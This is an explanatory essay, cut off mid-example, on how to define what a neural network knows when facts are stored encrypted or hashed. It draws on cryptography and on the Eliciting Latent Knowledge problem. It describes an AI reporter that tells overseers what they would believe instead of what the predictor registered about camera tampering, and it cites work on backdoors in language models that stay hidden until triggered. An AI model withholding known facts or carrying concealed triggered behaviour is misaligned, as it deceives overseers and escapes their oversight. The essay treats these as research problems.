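# Does a network know what it stores in hidden form? Definitions of knowledge by cost, and their dependence on the observer

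## What it means to say that a network knows a fact

Latent knowledge is what a trained model knows, whether or not its outputs reveal it. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. Training stores facts in the weights in forms that researchers can only partly read, and a branch of AI safety research tries to extract them. These researchers talk about what a model "knows" without an agreed definition of the word. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge in language models, lists the lack of an agreed definition among its limitations and uses a behavioural one, based on what a model outputs.

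Whether a network knows a fact can depend heavily on how we define knowledge, as encryption shows. Suppose somebody encrypts a table of ten thousand facts and places the result, called the ciphertext, among the weights of a network. The network does not contain the key, the short secret number that turns the ciphertext back into readable text. In one sense the facts are all there. Because the table is far longer than the key, almost certainly only one key turns the ciphertext into sensible text, so the weights determine every entry. Someone with the key can read the table in a moment, but it looks like noise to anyone else, and the network runs exactly as it would if the table were noise.

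Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave safety researchers a reason to care about such questions. They imagine an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out whichever sequence leads to footage that people like. Some sequences lead to such footage only because they tamper with the camera while the diamond disappears. The predictor forecasts that footage correctly, which it could hardly do without registering the tampering somewhere in its computation. So it seems to know something that the people judging the footage do not.

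The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. But people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two different reporters score equally well. One translates the predictor's internal state into human terms, while the other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and repeats that. Their answers differ only when the camera deceives the person. We can say that the second reporter withheld something, and was not merely ignorant, only if we can say that the predictor knew about the tampering.

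Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this dilemma as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment, and the agent's picture of it, as causal diagrams, and they count an answer as honest if it names the value that the agent's picture makes most probable. They then prove that a training strategy with no preference among equally capable agents may produce one that simulates its evaluator, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, so long as it would make some elsewhere. The proof needs agents with beliefs, but they note that philosophy has no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and they use the word in its common-sense meaning. They also assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, which sets aside differences in computing power. That is a fair simplification for many questions about honesty, but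 it removes the puzzle of the encrypted table, because an agent that made optimal use of the ciphertext would already have decrypted it.

The available definitions of knowledge fall into three families, based on what the network's weights contain, how the network uses that information, or how much effort it takes to extract it.

### Containment and use

On a definition by containment, a network knows a fact if its weights determine the fact, so that an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could infer the fact from the weights. This definition doesn't depend on an observer, and it clearly counts the encrypted table as knowledge. But it counts nearly everything else as knowledge too. A network that stores the product of two large primes would know both primes, even if no computer on Earth could factor the number. A network that represents the positions of a row of dominoes would know how every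 one of them will fall. For safety purposes this breadth does no harm in itself, because the worry is that models know more than their overseers are told, and a reporter that tells too much is welcome. But such a reporter would have to make inferences of unlimited difficulty, and nobody can build one that does.

Christiano and colleagues take a different approach in an appendix headed "What does 'knowledge' mean?". They imagine a model that answers A to a question when the correct answer was A′, and they list features that together strongly suggest the model knew A′ was correct. Several concern the question. It must be unambiguously about something in the world, Z, and the two answers must differ widely. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must also understand how people use the relevant words well enough to answer correctly wherever people can check.

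The remaining criteria concern the computation, and they do most of the work:

- Z must matter to the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
- Some feature of the computation must correlate robustly with Z, and that correlation must be causally responsible for the model's achieving a lower loss.
- On the very input in question, the model's outputs must do significantly better in the real world, where A′ is right, than in a counterfactual world where A is the better answer, and they must do so because of that same feature.

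In the vault example, Z is the tampering. A predictor that didn't track the tampering would predict footage of an empty pedestal, which wouldn't match the actual footage.

This is a use-based definition in outline, though Christiano and colleagues decline to call it a definition: "We don't pretend to have a formal definition." They do not offer the criteria as necessary conditions, have no test for them in an arbitrary case, and ultimately rely on human judgment. Their defence is that every approach they had examined fails in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew. Such cases are enough for finding counterexamples, but they help less with deliberately hidden facts, where people disagree from the start about whether the model knows. Still, by these criteria, the network does not know the entries in the encrypted table, because nothing in its computation tracks them and swapping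 in a different scrambled table would not change its performance.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) defends a related view, that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. For Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that causally guides its behaviour. Conforming to the rule is not enough. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and its correct answers don't show which rule guides it. Researchers can find out by intervening on its internal structure. In Budding's main example, researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin, and the model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Identifying such structures takes interpretative work and, as Budding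 concedes in a footnote, an observer with suitable concepts, since a structure that can't be described in everyday vocabulary may have a technical description. So the use-based view also depends somewhat on the observer, though this dependence is of a milder kind than a missing key produces.

A harder objection is that the use-based criteria can be too strict. Suppose the predictor infers that someone has placed a screen in front of the camera. From then on, nothing that happens behind the screen affects the footage or the loss. By the use-based criteria, the predictor knows none of what happens there, even if its internal state still represents the thief walking off with the diamond, which is the sort of fact the overseers would want. The definition would still have this flaw even if training rarely maintained representations that don't help reduce the loss, and that claim about training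 is itself a guess.

### Definitions by cost

Alignment researchers had earlier distinguished accessible from inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information also supplies it. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking may not be, even if a model predicts her words correctly by modeling her thoughts. In that case, nearly all the work is already done, and only a final translation step is missing. A cost-based definition takes into account how hard that step is, so that a model knows a fact if some procedure can extract it within a stated budget.

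The best-known formal attempt, L-knowledge, came out of online discussion of the 2021 report. The thought behind it is that knowledge has to be feasible to use. A programmer who owns a book with a superb sorting algorithm in it can look the algorithm up when a job calls for it, and in a practical sense knows how to sort fast. A programmer with an encrypted copy of the same book cannot, and does not. To make this exact, take a hidden variable X, say whether the diamond is in the vault, and consider programs that read a complete record of the predictor's computation in some situation. Such a program returns two bits. The first states whether it can decide X in this situation, and the second, if so, gives the value of X. Let K be the length of the program in bits and T its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in a situation if some program that is never wrong when it claims to decide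 returns a yes as its first bit there, and

K + log₂ T < L.

A 40-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 40 + 20 = 60, so it establishes L-knowledge for every L above 60. Adding one bit to the program raises the score as much as doubling the running time.

The first output bit lets a program abstain. Without it, knowledge would exist only where a program could decide X in every situation. But a program that can abstain can also recognise a single situation, print the correct answer for it from memory, and abstain everywhere else, so above some value of L everything counts as known.

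One commenter based an objection on this. There are fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits, and each settles at most one variable, so for any given L only about 2^L things in the universe are L-knowable. Raising L increases that number, but if L is too large, the loophole makes every answer a trivial yes. The commenter feared that, for programs of realistic size, no L is both large enough to cover enough things and small enough to avoid the loophole. At an L of 1,000, the count already exceeds the number of questions anybody could ever ask, so the upper limit on L is the more serious problem. But that limit depends on accepting a program that is right in a single situation, and it matters much less if the program has to be right in many.

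The reply from the report's side returned to defining knowledge by use. A model should count as knowing X only when it behaves differently depending on X and gets a lower loss by doing so. Besides being intuitive, this definition offers some hope that the reporter need not be much more complex than the predictor, plus an allowance for the human's own concepts, because the reporter has to deliver only what the predictor uses. However, a later contributor to the discussion pointed out that useful questions often require a further step. A predictor may represent where the diamond is and where the vault's walls are without ever computing whether the diamond is inside the walls, and such steps can accumulate without limit.

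### A general form

In its general form, a cost-based definition of knowledge specifies a family of questions F, a form of access A to the model M, a budget B and a tolerated error rate ε.

*M knows the answers to F, relative to A and B, if some procedure that stays within B, and reaches M only through A, answers the questions in F with accuracy at least 1 − ε.*

Experimenters routinely fill in these blanks, often without saying so. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits a language model with latent knowledge of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier. The access is sampling and the budget is 50 samples. A model that gives the right identifier one time in a hundred passes this test about 40% of the time, but would almost always pass with 1,000 samples. The test also requires someone who already has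 the answer, because anyone else could not tell which of the 50 identifiers to believe.

An observer's access to a model can matter even more than their computation budget. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's explicit knowledge, which one can obtain by sampling answers within a fixed computation budget, from its implicit knowledge, which algorithms can compute within such a budget from the probabilities the model assigns to text. The paper's simplest example is the probability p of a particular sentence. Someone with access to the probabilities can read p off at once, while someone who can only sample needs on the order of 1/p samples before the sentence appears. For a sentence of twenty words, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last, that is about 10²⁰ samples.

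*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the method scores the right one higher. External methods may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods may use its intermediate computations. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, a simple linear classifier that read the internal states beat every external method tested, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Whether a model "knows" such an answer depends on which scoring method one allows.

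The measure used in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) is the set of facts that a fixed questioning procedure would extract from a model if it could run forever. The paper calls this a "pipeline-dependent quantity" and denies that it is an intrinsic property of the model. Such judgments about what a model knows are observer-relative, meaning that they are true or false only with respect to a given observer's access, computing power and prior information. People disagree about whether that is a defect. Other fields accept similar concepts. Machine learning theorists define usable information as the information about a fact that a given class of limited observers can extract from data, and cryptographers define a knowledge extractor as an efficient procedure that obtains a secret from any machine able to prove that it has the secret.

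The definition needs a family of questions because any single yes-or-no question can be answered without the model. Either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, so every model would count as knowing the answer to everything. For a million independent questions, a list of the answers takes a million bits, or about 530,000 if it may be wrong one time in ten. A procedure limited to a much shorter length can't contain such a list, so it has to get the answers another way. Gekhman and colleagues take a similar precaution when they require that the classifier not be fitted on the fact under test. Because a procedure can answer some questions, such as sums, unaided, the definition should also require that it do markedly worse without access to the model.

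### Description cost and search cost

The words "some procedure" don't specify whether anybody can find it, so we need to distinguish two costs. The description cost of a fact is the length of the shortest procedure for reading it out, including any key. The search cost is the amount of computation an elicitor, the person or program trying to get the fact out, needs to find such a procedure starting without the key.

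The distinction between description cost and search cost matters little for ordinary facts. Gekhman and colleagues needed only about 2,000 questions with known answers to train their classifier. For the encrypted table, the search cost exceeds the description cost by about as much as it can. A short procedure for reading the table consists of a standard decryption routine and the key, which is typically 128 bits, about as many as sixteen letters of text. This procedure is too short to contain ten thousand facts, so they must come from the weights, and by description cost the network knows them. An elicitor without the key faces 2¹²⁸ candidates. Trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take roughly ten trillion years, and cipher designers aim to ensure that no other method is much faster, so by search cost the network does not know the facts.

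L-knowledge combines a program's length and the logarithm of its running time into one score. A program with the key written into it needs 128 bits for the key and takes almost no time to run. A program that tries every key until readable text appears is very short but takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the logarithm of that is 128. The two programs therefore score about the same. Both scores are also small compared with any budget generous enough for everyday facts, since a linear classifier with a few thousand parameters takes tens of thousands of bits to write out in full. So the owner of the encrypted book counts as knowing its contents, which the definition was meant to rule out. The original proposal acknowledged that a translation might be easy to run once found and still infeasible to find. But the formula requires only that a program exist, and a program containing the key always exists.

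### Some terms from cryptography

Cryptography is largely the study of that gap. Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. Decrypting with the key is efficient, since doubling the key's length makes the work only a few times greater, but trying every key is not, since doubling the length squares the number of guesses. The definition is coarse, because an algorithm whose running time grows as the fiftieth power of the size would count as efficient even though it would be useless in practice. But it lets cryptographers prove results that don't depend on any particular machine.

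A one-way function can be computed efficiently but is hard to reverse. Given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, because recovering the primes from the product appears to be hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which would settle the central open question about the limits of efficient computation. Results that rest on one-way functions are therefore conditional. If such functions exist, no efficient observer can recover the secret, though an observer with unlimited computing power might.

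An observer with black-box access to a model can only send it queries and see the replies, while one with white-box access can read all its weights. Access to output probabilities, as in the work of Hongler and colleagues, gives more than the replies alone but far less than the weights. Even white-box access may not settle every question about what a network knows, because a program can be obfuscated, or rewritten so that it still works but nobody can efficiently read its inner workings. In the ideal case, studying the rewritten code would reveal nothing beyond what running it would show.

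A ciphertext can't be used until someone decrypts it, so the encrypted table fails the use-based criteria. An obfuscated program, by contrast, can use a hidden fact on every input it receives and perform better as a result. Such a program knows the fact by the use-based criteria, even though finding the fact in its code would take too much computation for any efficient observer without the key.

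## A fact stored in encrypted form

The definitions are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose that ten thousand devices each have an access code of 100 random bits, which makes one million bits in all, and that a network holds the codes in its weights. It could hold them in any of five ways:

- (a) Plainly. The weights contain the codes as they are, and the network looks one up whenever a user asks for it.
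- (b) Encrypted, with the key also in the weights. The network decrypts whichever code it needs.
- (c) Encrypted under a 128-bit key that somebody keeps elsewhere. The network carries the ciphertext around and never uses it.
- (d) As hashes only. A hash function is a one-way function that turns each code into a fingerprint, here of 256 bits. When a user types in a code, the network computes its hash and compares it with the stored one. So it can check a code but can't produce one. Many websites store passwords in this way.
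- (e) Under a one-time pad that somebody keeps elsewhere. The pad is a string of random bits as long as the table, and its owner uses it only once. Wherever the pad has a 1, the owner flips the corresponding bit of the table, so that table bits 1011 and pad bits 0110 give 1101. Flipping the same bits again restores the table.

An elicitor also needs a way to recognise success. Because the codes are random, a wrong key turns the ciphertext in (c) into a list that looks as plausible as the true one. So suppose the elicitor owns a dozen of the devices and knows their codes. A wrong key has practically no chance of reproducing the 1,200 bits in those codes.

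### How the definitions classify the five networks

Description cost in this table counts only procedures that finish within about a day. Without that limit, a very short program could read (c) or (d) by trying every possibility.

| Storage | Containment | Use | Description cost | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Plain | Knows the codes | Knows the codes | A short lookup program | Small |
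| (b) Encrypted, key in the weights | Knows the codes | Knows the codes | A decryption routine and the key's location | Small, unless the program is obfuscated |
| (c) Encrypted, key elsewhere | Knows the codes | Does not know them | 128 bits of key and a standard routine | Up to 2¹²⁸ keys |
| (d) Hashes | Knows the codes | Knows only whether a guess is right | Most of a million bits | Up to 2¹⁰⁰ guesses |
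| (e) One-time pad | Does not know the codes | Does not know them | A million bits | No amount of computation is enough |

The key in (b) gives little protection against anyone with white-box access. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has about 16 billion places where a 128-bit string could begin, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second could try them all in 16 seconds. This search fails if the key is scattered across the weights, but the elicitor can still run the network and watch what it decrypts. Only obfuscation would prevent that. An elicitor with black-box access can get the fact only if the network answers.

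Without a key, an elicitor can't recover the facts from (c) or (e), or even tell the two networks apart, because no efficient test distinguishes the output of a good cipher from random bits. Yet by containment, the network in (c) knows a million bits of facts and the network in (e) knows none of them. In (e), every possible list of codes corresponds to some pad that would turn the same weights into that list. All pads are equally likely, so even a reasoner with unlimited time has no grounds for preferring the true list. Since the pad and the weights are each random on their own, we could just as well say that the pad stores the codes and the weights are the key.

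The difference between (c) and (e) appears once somebody supplies the key. A reader for (c) then needs only 128 extra bits, far too few to contain the codes. A reader for (e) needs a million, and a program that long could list the codes without using the network. So if we limit the length of the reader's description, the network in (c) counts as knowing the codes and the network in (e) does not.

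For the hashes in (d), whether the network knows the codes depends on the family of questions. It knows the answers to questions of the form "Is this the code for device 512?", uses them, and performs better because of them, but it doesn't know the answers to questions of the form "What is the code for device 512?" Gekhman and colleagues found an outwardly similar gap when their classifier recognised answers that never appeared in a model's samples. But more samples might have included those answers, whereas a network that holds only hashes has no codes to sample.

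A hash also hides an answer only if the answer is hard to guess. If the table had held a million separate yes-or-no answers, each with its own hash, anyone with the table could have recovered each answer in at most two guesses.

### The price of a search

At a billion keys a second, trying every 40-bit key takes about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key 2.3 years, and every 128-bit key about 10²² years. Each added bit doubles the work, and on average the search finds the right key after trying half of them. The five networks therefore differ in degree, and by search cost, network (c) would move from "does not know" to "knows" if its owner had chosen a 40-bit key. The time also depends on the speed of the machine. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in under three days.

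An elicitor can also be made shorter by leaving out some of the bits it needs and searching for them. An elicitor for (c) could contain 88 bits of the key and find the remaining 40 in 18 minutes. For (d), it could contain 70 bits of each code and use the hashes to find the other 30, which takes about a second per code and three hours for the whole table. It then needs 700,000 bits for the codes instead of a million, and the hashes supply the other 300,000. This doesn't work for the one-time pad, because an elicitor that lacks some bits of the pad can't check its guesses about them. The dozen known codes reveal only the stretches of pad that cover them.

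### Why mutual information misses the difference

Mutual information is information theory's standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Between the codes and the weights, it equals the initial uncertainty about the codes, which is one million bits, minus the uncertainty that remains for a reader who has the weights and makes perfect use of them.

For (a) and (b), no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is the full million bits. For (c), each of the 2¹²⁸ keys gives a different list, so 128 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 999,872 bits. The dozen known codes remove those 128 bits too. For (d), the mutual information is practically a million bits, because two codes almost never share a 256-bit hash, and for (e) it is zero.

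The mutual information for the ciphertext in (c) is within about a hundredth of one percent of that for the plain table, although nobody without the key can read any code from it. (c) and (e) are also at opposite ends of the scale, even though no efficient observer can distinguish them. Both results follow from the assumption of perfect use, which ignores the computation that decryption requires.

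Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a limited one. They describe an observer by a family V of predictors that the observer is able to run. Each predictor f takes some data x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to every possible answer y. A predictor pays a penalty of −log₂ f[x](y) for the answer that turns out to be right, so that certainty costs nothing and a coin-flip costs one bit. The observer's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve:

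H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ].

Write H_V(Y | ∅) for the same quantity when the predictor receives no data. The usable information is the improvement that the data bring:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller V, it depends on which predictors the observer can use.

To apply it to (c), let X be the ciphertext together with the dozen known codes, and let Y be one bit of some other device's code. Let V contain every efficient program, and suppose the owner draws a fresh key at random each time. Without X, the best prediction is fifty-fifty, which has a log loss of one bit. If the cipher is secure, no program in V does noticeably better after seeing X, so the usable information is practically zero, even though the mutual information is one bit.

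The result reverses if the key is fixed in advance. V then includes a program with that key written into it, which predicts Y perfectly, so the usable information rises to one bit. As with L-knowledge, it doesn't matter whether anyone could find that program. Usable information therefore behaves like a measure of search effort when keys are random and of description length when the key is fixed. A finished network has only one key, so the result for that network depends on whether the person applying the formula treats the key as given or unknown.

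Usable information also differs from Shannon's in that computation can increase it. In Shannon's theory, processing data never adds information about anything else, a result known as the data processing inequality. Suppose Y is whether two random bits differ, and the observer is a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs. No weighted sum of the two bits predicts Y better than chance, so the usable information is zero. Adding the product of the bits as a third input lets the same classifier predict Y perfectly, because the first bit plus the second minus twice the product equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they don't.

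Decryption is a larger case of the same thing. If the key in (c) had only 40 bits and the observer had one second of computing time, a one-second search would find the key about once in 1,100 tries, so the usable information would be around 0.0009 bits out of a possible one. If someone else then searches for 18 minutes and hands over the decrypted table, the observer has the whole bit. That person used only the ciphertext and the dozen known codes, so the mutual information is unchanged.

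### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also start from observers with limited computing power, but they ask how much such an observer can learn from a body of data as a whole. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a set running time, they pick the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. They call that program's length epiplexity and the average number of bits time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is the amount of structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks like noise.

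A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that passes for random. Its output shows how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ from older measures such as Shannon entropy. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits. To an observer who can't recover the seed, it has close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Ciphertext under a fresh key looks the same to such an observer.

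Finzi and colleagues also point out that Shannon information doesn't depend on the order of the data, and hashes show why order should matter to a limited observer. Someone who reads a code and then its hash can compute the hash, so only the code's 100 bits are unpredictable. Someone who reads the hash first finds its 256 bits unpredictable, and then the code's 100 bits as well. Shannon's theory gives a total of 100 bits in either order.

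But usable information is a better tool than epiplexity for deciding whether a network knows a particular fact. The access codes are random, so even the plain table in (a) has hardly any structure to learn, and its epiplexity is about as low as that of the ciphertext in (c). If the table held encyclopedia articles instead, encryption would destroy much of the learnable structure and lower the epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues offer epiplexity mainly for choosing training data, where learnable structure is what matters.

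### When a search gets cheaper

The computation needed for a search can also fall while the stored data stay unchanged. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, the inventors of the RSA encryption system, published an encrypted message in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. RSA lets anyone encrypt a message with a public number, but reading the message requires that number's two prime factors. The number in the challenge, called RSA-129, had 129 digits, and Rivest estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years.

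In April 1994, about 600 volunteers with some 1,600 computers, coordinated by Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland, decrypted the message, which read "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage". Computers had become faster since 1977, and the volunteers also used the quadratic sieve, a factoring method that Carl Pomerance had invented in 1981. The amount of information a reader must be given to decrypt the message has not changed. It is still about 210 bits, enough to specify the smaller prime, which has 64 digits.

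An elicitor's search cost depends on the methods it knows as well as on its machines, and those methods belong to its prior information. One could object that the search cost didn't change, since the quadratic sieve would have worked just as well in 1977 if anyone had thought of it. A theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1973 supports this objection. It shows that one fixed program, which runs all possible programs side by side and checks their answers, solves any problem with checkable answers as fast as the best program for it, up to a constant factor. But the constant grows exponentially with the length of that best program. For a program of 10,000 bits it is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so nobody could have used Levin's program in place of Pomerance's idea.

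A more recent case involves two groups of observers at the same moment. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies have not published their methods or named the algorithms. Three days earlier, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported, US security agencies had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

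The US National Security Agency wants its system operators to check for a list of algorithms, and outsiders have tried to work out from that list what is affected. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), one cryptographer concluded that a common class of 256-bit systems is probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while the security firm Bitsight read the list as only an inventory. As of 5 December there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use. But researchers who know the methods may need much less computation to decrypt some ciphertexts than outsiders with the same ciphertexts and computers. Anyone who recorded such messages years ago can keep them until the methods become public.

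### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted one of the best-known conjectures about how much computation search requires. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, for instance "x is true, or y is true, or z is false".

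Breaking a cipher is a problem of this kind. It has one variable for each bit of the key and each intermediate bit in the cipher's calculation, and its conditions ensure that the calculation turns the dozen known codes into the ciphertext in the weights. Any assignment that meets all the conditions contains a key that fits, so a sufficiently fast method for 3-SAT would also find keys.

Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm that needs only about 1.618ⁿ steps, or roughly 2^(0.69n), which is still exponential. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which such improvements have a limit. For some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

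Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves this false with an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the bound for OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

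The fraction log log n / √log n does shrink to zero, but extremely slowly.

The refutation does have one consequence for encryption in principle. If a family of ciphers has ever longer keys, and the whole encryption calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the key's length, then breaking such a cipher becomes a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables is also proportional to the key's length. So no such family can require work fully exponential in the key's length to break. The argument fails if the calculation grows even somewhat faster than the key, say as the length times its logarithm, because the extra variables then cancel the gain.

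The refutation changes nothing for the cipher in (c). The key has 128 bits, but the 3-SAT version of a real cipher has thousands of variables for the intermediate steps. With 10,000 variables, logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the fraction in OpenAI's bound is about 1.02. The bound is then slightly worse than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, whereas trying the keys directly takes 2¹²⁸ steps. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the faster of its two versions only does exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's algorithm.

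Fortnow describes the same obstacle for other famous problems. The new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Fortnow also notes that many results that assumed the hypothesis are now unsupported, though not disproved.

The refutation also doesn't undermine the assumption behind most cryptography, that one-way functions exist. The new running time is still far above any polynomial, so such functions may exist, and P versus NP remains open. Cryptographers have used systems vulnerable to faster-than-exponential attacks for decades. The best factoring methods have an exponent that grows only about as fast as the cube root of the number's length, and RSA's users responded by moving to keys of 2,048 bits or more. Even a proof that P equals NP would not help an elicitor recover a fact encrypted with a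 one-time pad, because every possible answer passes the check and a fast search cannot identify the right one.

Anthropic's work on lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new encryption standards, is another advance that matters only at enormous sizes. In November 2026 the company released a quantum algorithm that, once the problems are large enough, solves certain lattice problems much faster than researchers had believed possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, concluded that the algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack the current standards than known attacks do, and even those are far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the gain appears only when one parameter,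 the degree, is extremely large, while the standards fix it at 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG expects further improvements, but it is not yet known whether they will reduce the computation needed at those sizes.

The rate at which the computation needed for an elicitor's search grows with key length doesn't by itself settle whether anyone can read a particular network. We also have to state how much computation the search needs for a key of a given length, with the methods and machines available.

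### Networks hidden inside networks

The same distinctions apply when somebody hides a skill instead of a table. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) trained image classifiers whose weights perform a second, secret task when rearranged. A sender trains and publishes the network, and a receiver with the secret key can work out the right order. An inspector can read all the weights and knows the method and the secret task, but lacks the key.

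Hiding the skill barely reduced performance. A single network trained on four image tasks, each with its own key, scored 93.8% on a standard set of object photographs and 97.5% on German traffic signs. Networks trained on only one of these tasks scored 94.5% and 97.6%, respectively.

By description cost, the published network has the secret skill, because a key of a few hundred bits is enough to bring it out. This conclusion depends on the key being short. Guo and colleagues found that for many tasks, some reordering of a network's weights performs well even if the network was never trained on the task. Writing down an arbitrary reordering of a million weights takes about 18 million bits, which is enough that the skill could come from the reordering itself, just as the codes in (e) could come from the pad.

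The evidence that the secret task is hard to find is weaker than the paper suggests. Guo and colleagues prove that deciding whether any reordering performs the secret task well is NP-complete, and they conclude that detection is computationally infeasible. But the proof shows only that no efficient method works for every network, unless P equals NP. An efficient method might still work for most networks that a sender would actually produce. Cryptographers require a stronger guarantee, that a randomly chosen key is hard to find. The paper also acknowledges that each network in the experiments stored a separate set of normalisation values for every key, so an inspector who noticed the extra sets could infer that something was hidden.

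Language models can hide behaviour too. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes models built to show a hidden behaviour only when the input contains the right trigger.

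## How cryptographers define what a machine knows

In the 1980s, cryptographers defined what it means for a machine to know a secret. They needed a definition because in many of their protocols, one party should act only if another already knows some secret, and the other party is a distant computer whose software nobody else can inspect. Their definition is based on computational effort. A machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called the knowledge extractor, can use the machine to obtain it.

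Cryptographers' definition of knowledge comes from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which introduced zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser and colleagues defined knowledge relative to a stated amount of computing power, whereas logicians had usually assumed that participants had unlimited computing power and knew every logical consequence of their information. On the 1985 definition, a message conveys knowledge only if the recipient could not have computed it. A thousand random bits carry a thousand bits of Shannon information but no knowledge, because the recipient could have produced such bits by flipping coins. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The call would add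 no knowledge if the reporter could make up a conversation that nobody could tell from the real one.

Cryptographers needed to define what a machine knows for one of their own protocols. In it, a verifier generates numbers of two types and asks a prover which type each one is. Only the prover can classify arbitrary numbers, so a dishonest verifier could send numbers it had not generated and have the prover classify them. To prevent this, the prover answers only after the verifier has shown that it already knows the answer.

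Suppose a machine picks two large primes, multiplies them, erases them and outputs the product. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed that the machine knew the factors if an efficient program that had monitored it could now use it to compute them. The program may alter the machine's memory and run it again. They thought it too narrow to require that the factors were once written in the machine's memory, or that a program watching its every step could work them out, since a machine might be able to compute the factors easily without ever doing so.

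### Schnorr's protocol

The standard example is a login protocol that Schnorr (1991), in *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, adapted from earlier work. A small version uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Because 2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so exponents matter only modulo 11. The user picks a secret exponent, x = 7, and publishes y = 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

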